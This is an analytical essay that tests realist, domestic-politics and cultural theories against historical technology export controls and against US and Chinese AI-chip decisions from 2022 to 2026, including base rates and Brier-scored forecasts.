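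In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba. American companies that stood to lose millions then lobbied against the ban (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, 1987). In August 1988 Congress passed a law that barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but let its parent company keep selling to American consumers. Japan and Norway had already tightened their export laws. A realist could have predicted this, since both were allies under American protection, but the lobbying more easily explains the milder penalty.

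### Grain and the Siberian pipeline

President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980 in response to its invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had supplied 74% of Soviet grain imports in 1978-79, and the latest Soviet harvest had been poor. A realist would have expected the embargo to last only if other countries could not replace the American grain. A domestic-politics theorist would have expected it to end once farmers had enough influence over the president. A cultural theorist might have expected a gesture of moral outrage, but would have had little basis for predicting how long it would last.

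The US Agriculture Department expected the embargo to cut Soviet grain imports by about 9 million tons. Imports reached a record 31 million tons that season, some 3 to 6 million tons less than Moscow had probably planned to buy. Argentina, Canada, Australia and the European Community sold the Soviets more, and by late 1980 the Soviets were replacing virtually all the embargoed grain. The American share of Soviet grain imports fell to 23.5% in 1980-81. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it in April 1981. Realists and domestic-politics theorists would both have predicted that decision, but Congress also passed a law to stop presidents from singling out farm goods again, which suggests that pressure from farmers mattered more.

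Eight months later Reagan imposed an embargo of his own. After Poland's communist government declared martial law on December 13, 1981, he suspended licenses on December 29 for oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. This threatened a planned pipeline from Siberia that would help roughly double Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas by 1988. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), the State Department under Alexander Haig put the alliance first, while the Defense Department under Caspar Weinberger wanted to hurt the Soviet economy. Their positions fit the idea that officials take the view of the department they lead, although Haig's may also have come from his time commanding NATO's forces in Europe. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licenses.

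A realist who looked only at the Soviet threat would have expected the European allies to give up pipeline sales to the Soviet Union, whereas a domestic-politics theorist would have asked who stood to lose money. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that orders for Soviet pipelines might total $10 to 15 billion in the first half of the decade, enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries. Europeans also noticed that Reagan was asking them to give up these sales while American farmers kept selling grain to the Soviets.

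European governments told their companies to ignore the ban, and France threatened to take over the factory of Dresser-France, an American subsidiary, to make sure it delivered. Washington punished six European firms. That hurt their American business partners, and members of Congress began to consider a law to reverse the sanctions. Reagan dropped them on November 13, less than eleven months after imposing the first ones and less than five after extending them. He announced an agreement in which the allies promised to study East-West trade jointly and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas in the meantime. But demand for the gas was already weak, and France denied being part of any bargain.

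The domestic-politics forecast was the most accurate, both on Europe's refusal and on the speed of the retreat. Realists can fairly reply that their rule about alternatives was a reason for Reagan not to try, since a State Department study found that newly industrialized countries could make up most of the shortfall. In that case their theory would have been useful as advice, but it was a poor predictor of what Washington would do. The cultural account explains why Americans trusted technology as a weapon, but a forecaster using it would probably have expected Washington to persist longer.

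The US government estimated that the original controls would cost American firms $300 to 600 million in exports over three years. Caterpillar had held 85% of the Soviet market for pipelaying machines before Carter first restricted such exports in 1978. The company said its share had fallen to 15%, with the Japanese company Komatsu taking the rest. The Soviet Union finished the pipeline. OTA thought the sanctions might have delayed it but could not separate their effect from the usual delays in Soviet construction.

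### The chip dispute with Japan

The next target was Japan, an ally that depended on the United States for its defense and hosted bases Washington needed against the Soviet Union. If threats from rivals drive policy, the United States should have tolerated Japan's success in chips. A realist could also argue the opposite, since an ally may become an enemy, but should then expect Washington to protect the chips that mattered most to American power. A domestic-politics theorist would have expected policy to follow the wishes of the best-organized companies. A cultural theorist would have expected Americans to react strongly to losing a technological lead, whoever was overtaking them.

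According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, American firms' share of the open chip market fell from 60% in 1975 to less than 50% in 1985, while Japan's doubled to 40%. In 1986 the American and Japanese governments agreed that Japan would stop selling chips at unfairly low prices and would help foreign firms win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. On March 27, 1987, Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The dispute was mostly about prices and market share, so it is a less exact precedent for denial than CoCom is. But that same month Fujitsu gave up its attempt to buy Fairchild, an American chipmaker, after Weinberger and the commerce secretary objected.

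*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) traces the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement to the chipmakers' campaign. They had formed an association in 1977, and a third of the industry's jobs were in California, where senators from both parties took up the cause. The Commerce Department also opened a pricing case against Japan on its own initiative. Military reasons seem to have mattered less. The armed forces bought only about a tenth of American chip output by 1981, and the Pentagon's advisers published their report on the dangers of dependence in February 1987, after the agreement was in place.

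The agreement was also a strange way to hold Japan back. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that it set a minimum price for memory chips outside Japan. This guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese, and raised costs for American computer companies. Memory prices soared in 1988. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby the next year, and the 1991 renewal dropped the pricing rules. A government seeking relative gains would be unlikely to design such a policy. Domestic politics explains both the agreement and its revision, while the cultural account helps explain only the alarm that preceded them.

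Japan mostly gave in to American pressure. Foreign firms' share of its chip market reached 20.2% in late 1992, a little over a year after the original deadline. Japan was on its own, whereas the Western European governments that defied Reagan in 1982 had encouraged one another. Dependence on American protection doesn't explain the difference, because Western Europe was protected too.

### Satellites for China

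The Reagan administration decided in 1988 to let China launch American-made satellites. China's Long March rockets were closely related to its nuclear missiles, so advice on making the rockets more reliable could have military value. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which also promoted exports.

In February 1996 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral led a review of the accident that included Hughes, another satellite maker. In *China*, Kan (2003) describes the allegation that the two companies then gave the Chinese their findings without government approval. Loral denied having told China how to fix its rockets. It agreed to a $20 million civil penalty in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business, agreed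 to a $32 million penalty in 2003. In April 1998 newspapers reported the story and that Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. That autumn the Republican Congress moved licensing of satellite exports back to the State Department, effective March 15, 1999.

A defensive realist could have predicted the relaxation, because China was weak and the Soviet Union had gone. An offensive realist would have opposed any help with rockets from the start. But the balance of power barely changed between 1996 and 1998, so neither version of realism explains why Washington relaxed the controls and then reversed itself. A domestic-politics theorist would have expected exporters to win while few people were paying attention, and to lose once the opposition had a scandal to use. Partisanship only partly explains the outcome, since Democrats on the House committee that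 investigated the matter joined in approving its report unanimously. The faith in technological superiority that cultural theorists describe fits the reversal but not the earlier sales.

China lost foreign satellites in launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, but reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 through 2002. Kan notes that this raised the question of whether American help had contributed. After the rules tightened, China responded in two ways that a realist would have predicted: it built more satellites of its own and bought some from a European company that avoided American parts.

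### How often governments relax denial

These cases include five restrictions, each with a known date, on what a rival could buy. The dispute with Japan is not one of them, because Washington was not withholding a technology that Japan wanted to import.

| Restriction | Began | First major relaxation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's Korean War list | by November 1951 | August 1954 | under 3 years |
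| CoCom's stricter rules for China | 1952 | 1957 | about 5 years |
| Grain embargo | January 1980 | April 1981 | 15 months |
| Pipeline sanctions | December 1981 | November 1982 | under 11 months |
| Satellite law | March 1999 | none for China by December 2026 | over 27 years so far |

One of the five restrictions eased within a year, and four had eased within about five years. If the yearly chance were constant, four out of five in five years would imply about 28% a year. But the five were in force for a combined total of about 37 years, counting each until it eased and the satellite law up to now. Four relaxations in 37 years is about 11% a year. The same small table therefore supports two very different base rates, mostly because of the satellite law.

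The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember the pipeline sanctions because they collapsed quickly. The share of restrictions relaxed within a year would have been lower if the cases had included the American embargo on all trade with China, which began in 1950 and lasted about two decades, or the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, which Washington kept in place until Japan attacked. Counting individual goods would also have lowered it. CoCom's list shrank by only 12 items, or 7%, between 1965 and 1976, although exceptions made the controls looser than that figure suggests. Even if the five restrictions had been a random sample, one relaxation within a year would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

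The Soviet case is also an imperfect analogy for chip controls. The Jamestown Foundation notes that the Soviet bloc chose to trade little with the West, whereas China is deeply integrated into the world economy. More American companies therefore lose money when Washington denies China a technology, and they have more reason to lobby for looser controls.

The table suggests that controls last longer when the president cannot lift them alone. Reagan could end the grain and pipeline embargoes himself, and both were gone within 15 months. CoCom's members had to agree among themselves, which took years, and the satellite restriction has lasted longest because Congress wrote it into law. A forecaster might therefore start between 11% and 28% a year, then go higher for a control the president can lift alone and lower for one that needs a vote in Congress. Most American chip controls since 2022 are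 rules the executive branch issued on its own.

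## American decisions on AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

Donald Trump has reversed several of the controls that the United States has placed on chip exports to China since 2022, one of them after about three months. These decisions are a more direct test of the theories than older precedents because they concern AI itself. They also include a step that officials delayed for more than a year, which a list of published rules would omit.

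### The Biden controls and the diffusion rule

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the chips best suited to training AI and of the machines for making advanced chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that the United States acted because leaders in both countries thought AI would be critical to military and economic power, and because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it hard to deny chips to the military while still selling them to civilian buyers.

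BIS soon had to fix the rule. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials had put too much weight on the speed of the links between chips, which manufacturers could understate or adjust after a sale. They had also underestimated what Chinese developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In October 2023 BIS published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had modified for China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the aims as broadly unchanged since 2022.

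All three families of theory fit these steps, because China could not get comparable chips elsewhere, the same officials stayed in charge, and the goal was technological superiority.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to stop China from getting around the export controls through other countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips freely, most others would face limits on their total computing power, and BIS would refuse nearly all sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule would also have restricted the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

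The balance of power had hardly changed in those four months, but a new coalition had taken office. A realist could explain dropping the limits on Malaysia by arguing that strict limits might have pushed countries like it toward Huawei. That argument would not explain leaving Chinese companies free to rent the newest American chips there.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules. In July the administration promised to grant the licenses, and in August BIS approved the H20 and a similar chip from AMD on the condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that this condition might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a federal statute that forbids BIS to charge for licenses.

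Huawei's chips had not improved much between April and July, but Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump, and Beijing had agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. A domestic-politics theorist would emphasize the meeting, while a realist would emphasize the magnets, since American factories depended on them. Neither kind of realist had a reason to predict the 15% share. It would bring in $1.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, which is trivial beside the federal budget and doesn't affect the balance of power.

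In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing performance. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other conditions, the rule caps exports at half the volume that Nvidia ships to American customers, requires buyers to screen remote users, and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The government also charged a 25% tariff, according to Axios's *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi 2026). Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them first. The government could therefore collect the money as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows.

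When the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, China's best models were some months behind America's, and the president favored selling. The illustrative chance of approval for a near-leading chip in those conditions was 15% under neoclassical realism and 60% under domestic-politics theories. The approval was therefore four times as likely under domestic-politics theories, which counts as evidence for them. But the H200 was a generation old, and readers who think that is too old to count as near-leading should give the decision less weight.

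### Two arguments about power

Supporters of denying China advanced chips say that every one it gets adds to its power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that H200 sales help China develop better models by giving it more high-end chips than it could otherwise obtain.

Supporters of chip sales also argue in terms of power. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own and keep it dependent on the United States. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

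Grieco's formula for relative gains, U = V - k(W - V), shows how people who fear China equally can make either argument. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to the United States (V) and 6 to China (W), and the weight on the gap between them (k) is 2. Selling is then worth 2 - 2(6 - 2) = -6 to the United States. If Washington refuses, Chinese customers buy from Huawei, which uses the money to improve its chips. Refusing is worth -4 if China gains 2 from this and -8 if it gains 4, so Washington should refuse in the first case and sell in the second. The two choices are equal when China gains 3.

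The rivalry may determine k, but structural realism still could not predict whether Washington would choose denial or dependence without a separate estimate of how much Huawei gains from a protected home market. If officials had been following such an estimate, policy should have changed in response to news about Huawei. Instead, the reversal on the H20 followed a trade deal and a lobbying campaign. The dependence argument also requires Chinese companies to keep buying American chips, and Beijing had begun to discourage them from doing so by September 2025.

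### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centers and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of passing them on to China. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that the company and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips to China over two years.

*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that U.S. investigators opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected one of its sites. Yet Commerce did not put the company on the Entity List at the time. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, halted the department's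 investigation after Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had asked Commerce to hand over the case, which is less damaging, though both accounts could be true.

The Financial Times reported that Commerce was delaying the listing although several other agencies were pushing for it. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo 2026), published by Axios on November 11, 2026, describes a meeting in the White House Situation Room on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson denied that this conversation took place.

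In another story that day, the same reporters wrote that the defense secretary, the trade representative and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, sided with Bessent. The group went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that acting would start a trade war. Trump told them to go ahead, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". According to Caputo and Curi, Trump had already approved action against suspected chip diversion in May and August, but Commerce had not carried it out.

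On November 13 Bessent confirmed part of this on television. He said that four departments and agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Commerce listed the company ten days later (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the notice cites a significant risk of diversion but does not say that any diversion had occurred.

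The affair supports some parts of the bureaucratic-politics account and contradicts others. The maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit" would have predicted officials' positions poorly. Bessent led the trade talks with Beijing and had the most to lose from upsetting them, yet he argued for the tougher policy. The maxim gave no clear prediction for Lutnick because Commerce both promotes and controls exports. The two men had also been rivals since both sought the Treasury job after the 2024 election.

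The voting rules were also a poor guide to what happened. An interagency committee can add companies to the Entity List by majority vote, yet as of November 11 Commerce had not added any in more than a year. In June, Lutnick decided against listing more than 100 firms, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. State, Defense and Treasury could formally have outvoted Commerce whenever Treasury took part, but Commerce's role in leading the committee and issuing the rules seems to have mattered more than the number of votes.

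A forecaster who relied only on the president's stated decisions would have wrongly expected a listing by the summer. This error is evidence against the view that presidents simply override their agencies, though one official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met alone with Trump to change Trump's mind. Trump may not have had a firm view, which is one of the conditions under which Kohl found that bureaucratic politics flourishes.

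Realists would have correctly predicted that Washington would eventually act, but they could not have predicted when. A classified memo had warned Trump and his officials in May that American intelligence suspected a Megaspeed employee of being a Chinese agent. The main change by November was that newspapers were writing about the company and senators of both parties were demanding answers. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the issue's salience had jumped for people who already opposed the sales. Most of what is known about the administration's internal deliberations comes from unnamed officials, some of whom had reason to blame Lutnick for a decision that had become embarrassing.

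Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10 and then withdrew. *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026) reports that he agreed again after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. The hearing is now due on December 17, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

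### The remote-access rule

After the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, exporters were unsure which of the older controls still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement dated from 2023. But Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. The American company Oracle, for example, had a $7 billion deal to lease chips to China's Tencent. According to Rogelberg's account of a New York Times report, some Trump officials wanted to cancel the deal, and Lutnick objected because canceling it would stop the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

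BIS released the rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its threshold equals about 760 H200s, which is small for an AI data center. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers now also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though most American companies operating there are exempt. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule therefore restores some of the restrictions Trump had abandoned 18 months earlier.

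BIS regulated the shipment of chips to data centers partly because its authority over renting out access to them was uncertain. The House had passed a bill on January 12, 2026, to settle the question, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the bill had not become law.

There are several explanations for the rule's timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department "scrambling" to look tough after the Megaspeed reports, but also notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before a meeting. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that officials had been working on the rule for some time. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its contents.

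The Commerce Department's own press release is the clearest sign of the bureaucratic struggle. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely announce that others wrote their rules. But *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick keeps wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Forecasts of how strictly Washington will apply the rule therefore still need to account for who runs Commerce.

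### Scoring the decisions

The next table turns the record into yes-or-no questions. The probability of a yes is 80% if a theory implies a yes, 20% if it implies a no, and 50% if it points neither way. Allowing only these three values makes it harder to pick convenient numbers in hindsight. The forecasts are hypothetical and use only information that was public a month before each decision.

| Question | Answer | Structural realism | Domestic politics | Strategic culture |
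|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: restrict the best AI chips? | Yes | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 2023 and 2024: extend the controls? | Yes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| January 2025: issue the diffusion rule? | Yes | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| April 2025: restrict the H20? | Yes | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| May 2025: drop the diffusion rule? | Yes | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| July 2025: let H20 sales resume? | Yes | 50% | 80% | 20% |
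| December 2025: allow H200 sales? | Yes | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| November 2025 to October 2026: add any company to the Entity List? | No | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| November 2026: restrict rented chips? | Yes | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Domestic politics predicted these decisions best. Realism and the cultural theory both scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The cultural forecaster expected Americans to protect their technological lead every time, and so missed every relaxation of the export controls. Realism gives no clear prediction about H20 exports because Huawei already made chips with at least as much processing performance, but not enough of them.

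The entries most open to dispute concern the trade truce. A realist could say that China's control of rare earths gave Washington reason to resume H20 sales and leave the Entity List alone. Changing those two forecasts improves realism's score to 0.20. But China still had that control in November 2026, when Washington restricted rented chips and risked the truce. A realist who applied the argument consistently would have forecast that decision wrongly and scored 0.26.

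The domestic-politics theory also failed to predict the same rule, because in mid-October a forecaster would have expected officials to avoid trouble before a summit. If the forecaster had known about the Megaspeed reports, the forecast would have been 80% and the theory's average score 0.11. Needing those reports is a weakness of the theory, since nobody can predict a scandal by studying coalitions. Averaging the realist and domestic-politics probabilities for each question gives a score of 0.18, no worse than domestic politics alone to two decimal places.

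Six of the nine answers come from one president's second term and share many causes, so the table provides far fewer than nine independent tests. Theories based on domestic politics would probably predict decisions less accurately under a president with firmer views on China.

### Did the best chips stay restricted?

Realists can reasonably reply to this scoring that, over the four years, the most advanced chips stayed off-limits to China and Washington changed its mind only about older ones. Morrison Foerster likewise sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The table below compares the processing performance of the best Nvidia chip that China could buy with that of Nvidia's leading chips, as a check on the realists' claim.

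| Period | Best Nvidia chip on sale to China | Compared with Nvidia's leading chips |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to October 2023 | H800 | same as an H100, but with slower links |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 15% of an H100, then 7% of a B200 |
| April to July 2025 | none without a new license | - |
| August to December 2025 | H20 | 7% of a B200 |
| Since January 2026 | H200 | 44% of a B200 |

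The claim is true of direct sales of the newest generation of chips. Washington never licensed the B200 or Nvidia's other main Blackwell chips for China, although Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version. A realist who predicted that he would not allow sales of the best chips would have been right.

But the H200 has more memory than the H100, Nvidia's best chip when Washington banned it in 2022, and matches its processing performance. By January 2026, the government was allowing sales that it had once considered too dangerous. The gap between the two countries, which realists can argue matters more than any fixed level, had also narrowed. China had previously been able to buy a chip with 7% of a B200's performance, and could now buy one with 44%.

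Chip rental is a bigger problem for the realist claim. When the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, it gave up planned limits on Chinese access to both the newest chips and older ones. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips that no one could legally ship to China and train a model on them. The realist claim holds for chips shipped to China, but for about 18 months it was wrong about which chips Chinese companies could use.

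### Chip limits in the defense bill

Congress may soon make it harder for a president to reverse course. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to limit chip sales to China. Accounts of its progress since then differ because it has moved as part of a larger bill. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers were adding three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

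Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that the two companies asked the White House to remove or soften the chip measures. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, argued against the measures on the grounds of protecting American technology in his column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Similar lobbying had succeeded in December 2025, when congressional leaders left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final defense bill even though the Senate had voted for it.

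Chip sellers are in a weaker position this time. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott backed adding the chip measures to the defense bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the final defense bill.

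Realists and domestic-politics theorists would both now expect the ban to become law, so its passage would not help decide between the two theories. The decision whether to renew it might. If the ban takes effect in January 2027 and lasts only the minimum term, Congress will have to make that decision by mid-2028. Realists should expect renewal unless China can make something nearly as good by then, whereas domestic-politics theorists should first ask whether Nvidia has recovered its influence.

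## Chinese decisions on chips and minerals, 2022 to 2026

In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese AI companies wanted the chips and the US government had allowed their sale, but the Chinese government would not admit them to the mainland in large numbers. This refusal is a better test of the theories than China's predictable protests against American controls, because governments seldom turn down something that would help their own companies catch up with a rival's. However, Chinese officials have not published the orders behind the refusal, so it is harder to tell which theory it supports.

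### State money for Chinese chips

In 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China, China set up a state investment fund for its chip industry, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in a second in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in a third in May 2024. The second round followed American penalties on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, and the third followed the chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

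A cultural theorist would point to the early start and a structural realist to the growth since. China's choices in the 1980s support the realist explanation. The government gave up its own airliner, the Y-10, and a Shanghai factory assembled American McDonnell Douglas jets instead. Officials also brought foreign carmakers into joint ventures, hoping to trade access to the Chinese market for technology. Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University, has long criticized these choices, arguing that companies learn to design products only by designing them. A fixed Chinese habit of self-reliance would have made such choices much less likely. The United States was then a partner against the Soviet Union, so depending on it was less dangerous.

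Xi Jinping gave a strategic reason for self-reliance in an April 2020 speech, which the party journal *Qiushi* published that autumn. He wanted supply chains that China could control and rely on at critical moments. He also wanted other countries to depend more on China, so that China could deter them from cutting off its supplies. A forecaster who took the speech seriously would have expected Beijing to refuse some American chips and to use mineral exports as leverage, but could not have predicted when.

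### Orders not to buy American chips

Chinese officials had begun to discourage the use of Nvidia's H20 chip before Washington banned it and then allowed it again in 2025. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that energy-efficiency rules from the National Development and Reform Commission in 2024 technically barred data centers from installing the chip. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration promised to license the H20, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia. Fudzilla reports that regulators suspected the chip could be tracked and shut down remotely, and that Nvidia denied it had these capabilities.

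Over the following weeks, companies received notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to late October. In September, the Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful Nvidia chip, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

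The much more powerful H200 met a similar response. In January 2026 customs authorities said it could not enter the country, and officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary (The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*). Two weeks later Beijing approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but one person quoted in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* said the terms were so restrictive that the companies did not place orders. In July officials offered a smaller number to companies that could explain how many they needed and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August.

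| H200 chips | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders by December 2025 | more than 2 million | The Standard |
| Beijing's conditional approvals, January 2026 | more than 400,000 | The Standard |
| Total that Beijing was considering, July 2026 | perhaps under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| Deliveries to each of several large companies by November 2026 | about 10,000 | AsiaOne |
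| Stock in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | AsiaOne |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Washington licensed these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped," so American licenses were not the main obstacle to shipment.

The refusal was expensive for Chinese companies. By late October an H200 server cost about three times as much in mainland China as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker workstation card. One person told Reuters that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of such orders (BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026)).

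### Dependence, chipmakers or pride?

Structural realists can explain the refusals as avoiding dependence. American officials had said publicly that they wanted Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Rhodium Group describes not relying on the main adversary as a core principle of Beijing's security policy. But under realism, China also has a reason to buy the chips until its own are nearly as good, because better AI would add to its power. This reasoning is consistent with refusing the H20, whose processing performance Huawei could already match, but not with refusing the H200, which was far more efficient than Huawei's chips for training large models.

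In the domestic-politics account, Chinese chipmakers and the ministries responsible for their industry prevailed over the AI companies. A person close to the regulators told the Financial Times in August 2025 that a "coalition" was pushing companies toward Chinese chips. The push followed tests of chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon.

The cultural explanation is that Chinese leaders value self-reliance for its own sake and resent humiliation. Regulators reportedly increased their pressure because they found Howard Lutnick's remarks about selling China inferior chips "insulting" (Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*). But the source, a person close to the regulators, also said Lutnick had given the coalition "one more reason" to act, so it must already have had others. The energy rules also came a year before his remarks.

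Beijing's exemptions are further evidence that it did not put self-reliance above everything else. In January officials discussed exceptions for university research. By July they were willing to allow H200s for training models, but asked companies to favor Chinese chips for running them. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese chips were unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Beijing was therefore limiting American chips to uses where Chinese ones still fell short, as both realists and domestic-politics theorists would expect.

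*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records of an October 2026 purchase by a university with close ties to the Chinese military. The purchase is hard to explain under any theory. If Beijing feared that the chips had hidden shutdown switches, it should have kept them from military-linked buyers first, though the university may have bought them without Beijing's approval.

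Huawei's output would help distinguish between the theories, but no one outside China knows it. Rhodium Group cites an estimate from inside the US government that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and other estimates of 700,000 or more. Even 700,000 would have covered only about a third of the H200 orders, counting one Huawei chip per H200. Beijing therefore rejected the H200 well before Huawei could replace it, which fits the domestic-politics account better than a realist rule that states wait for a substitute.

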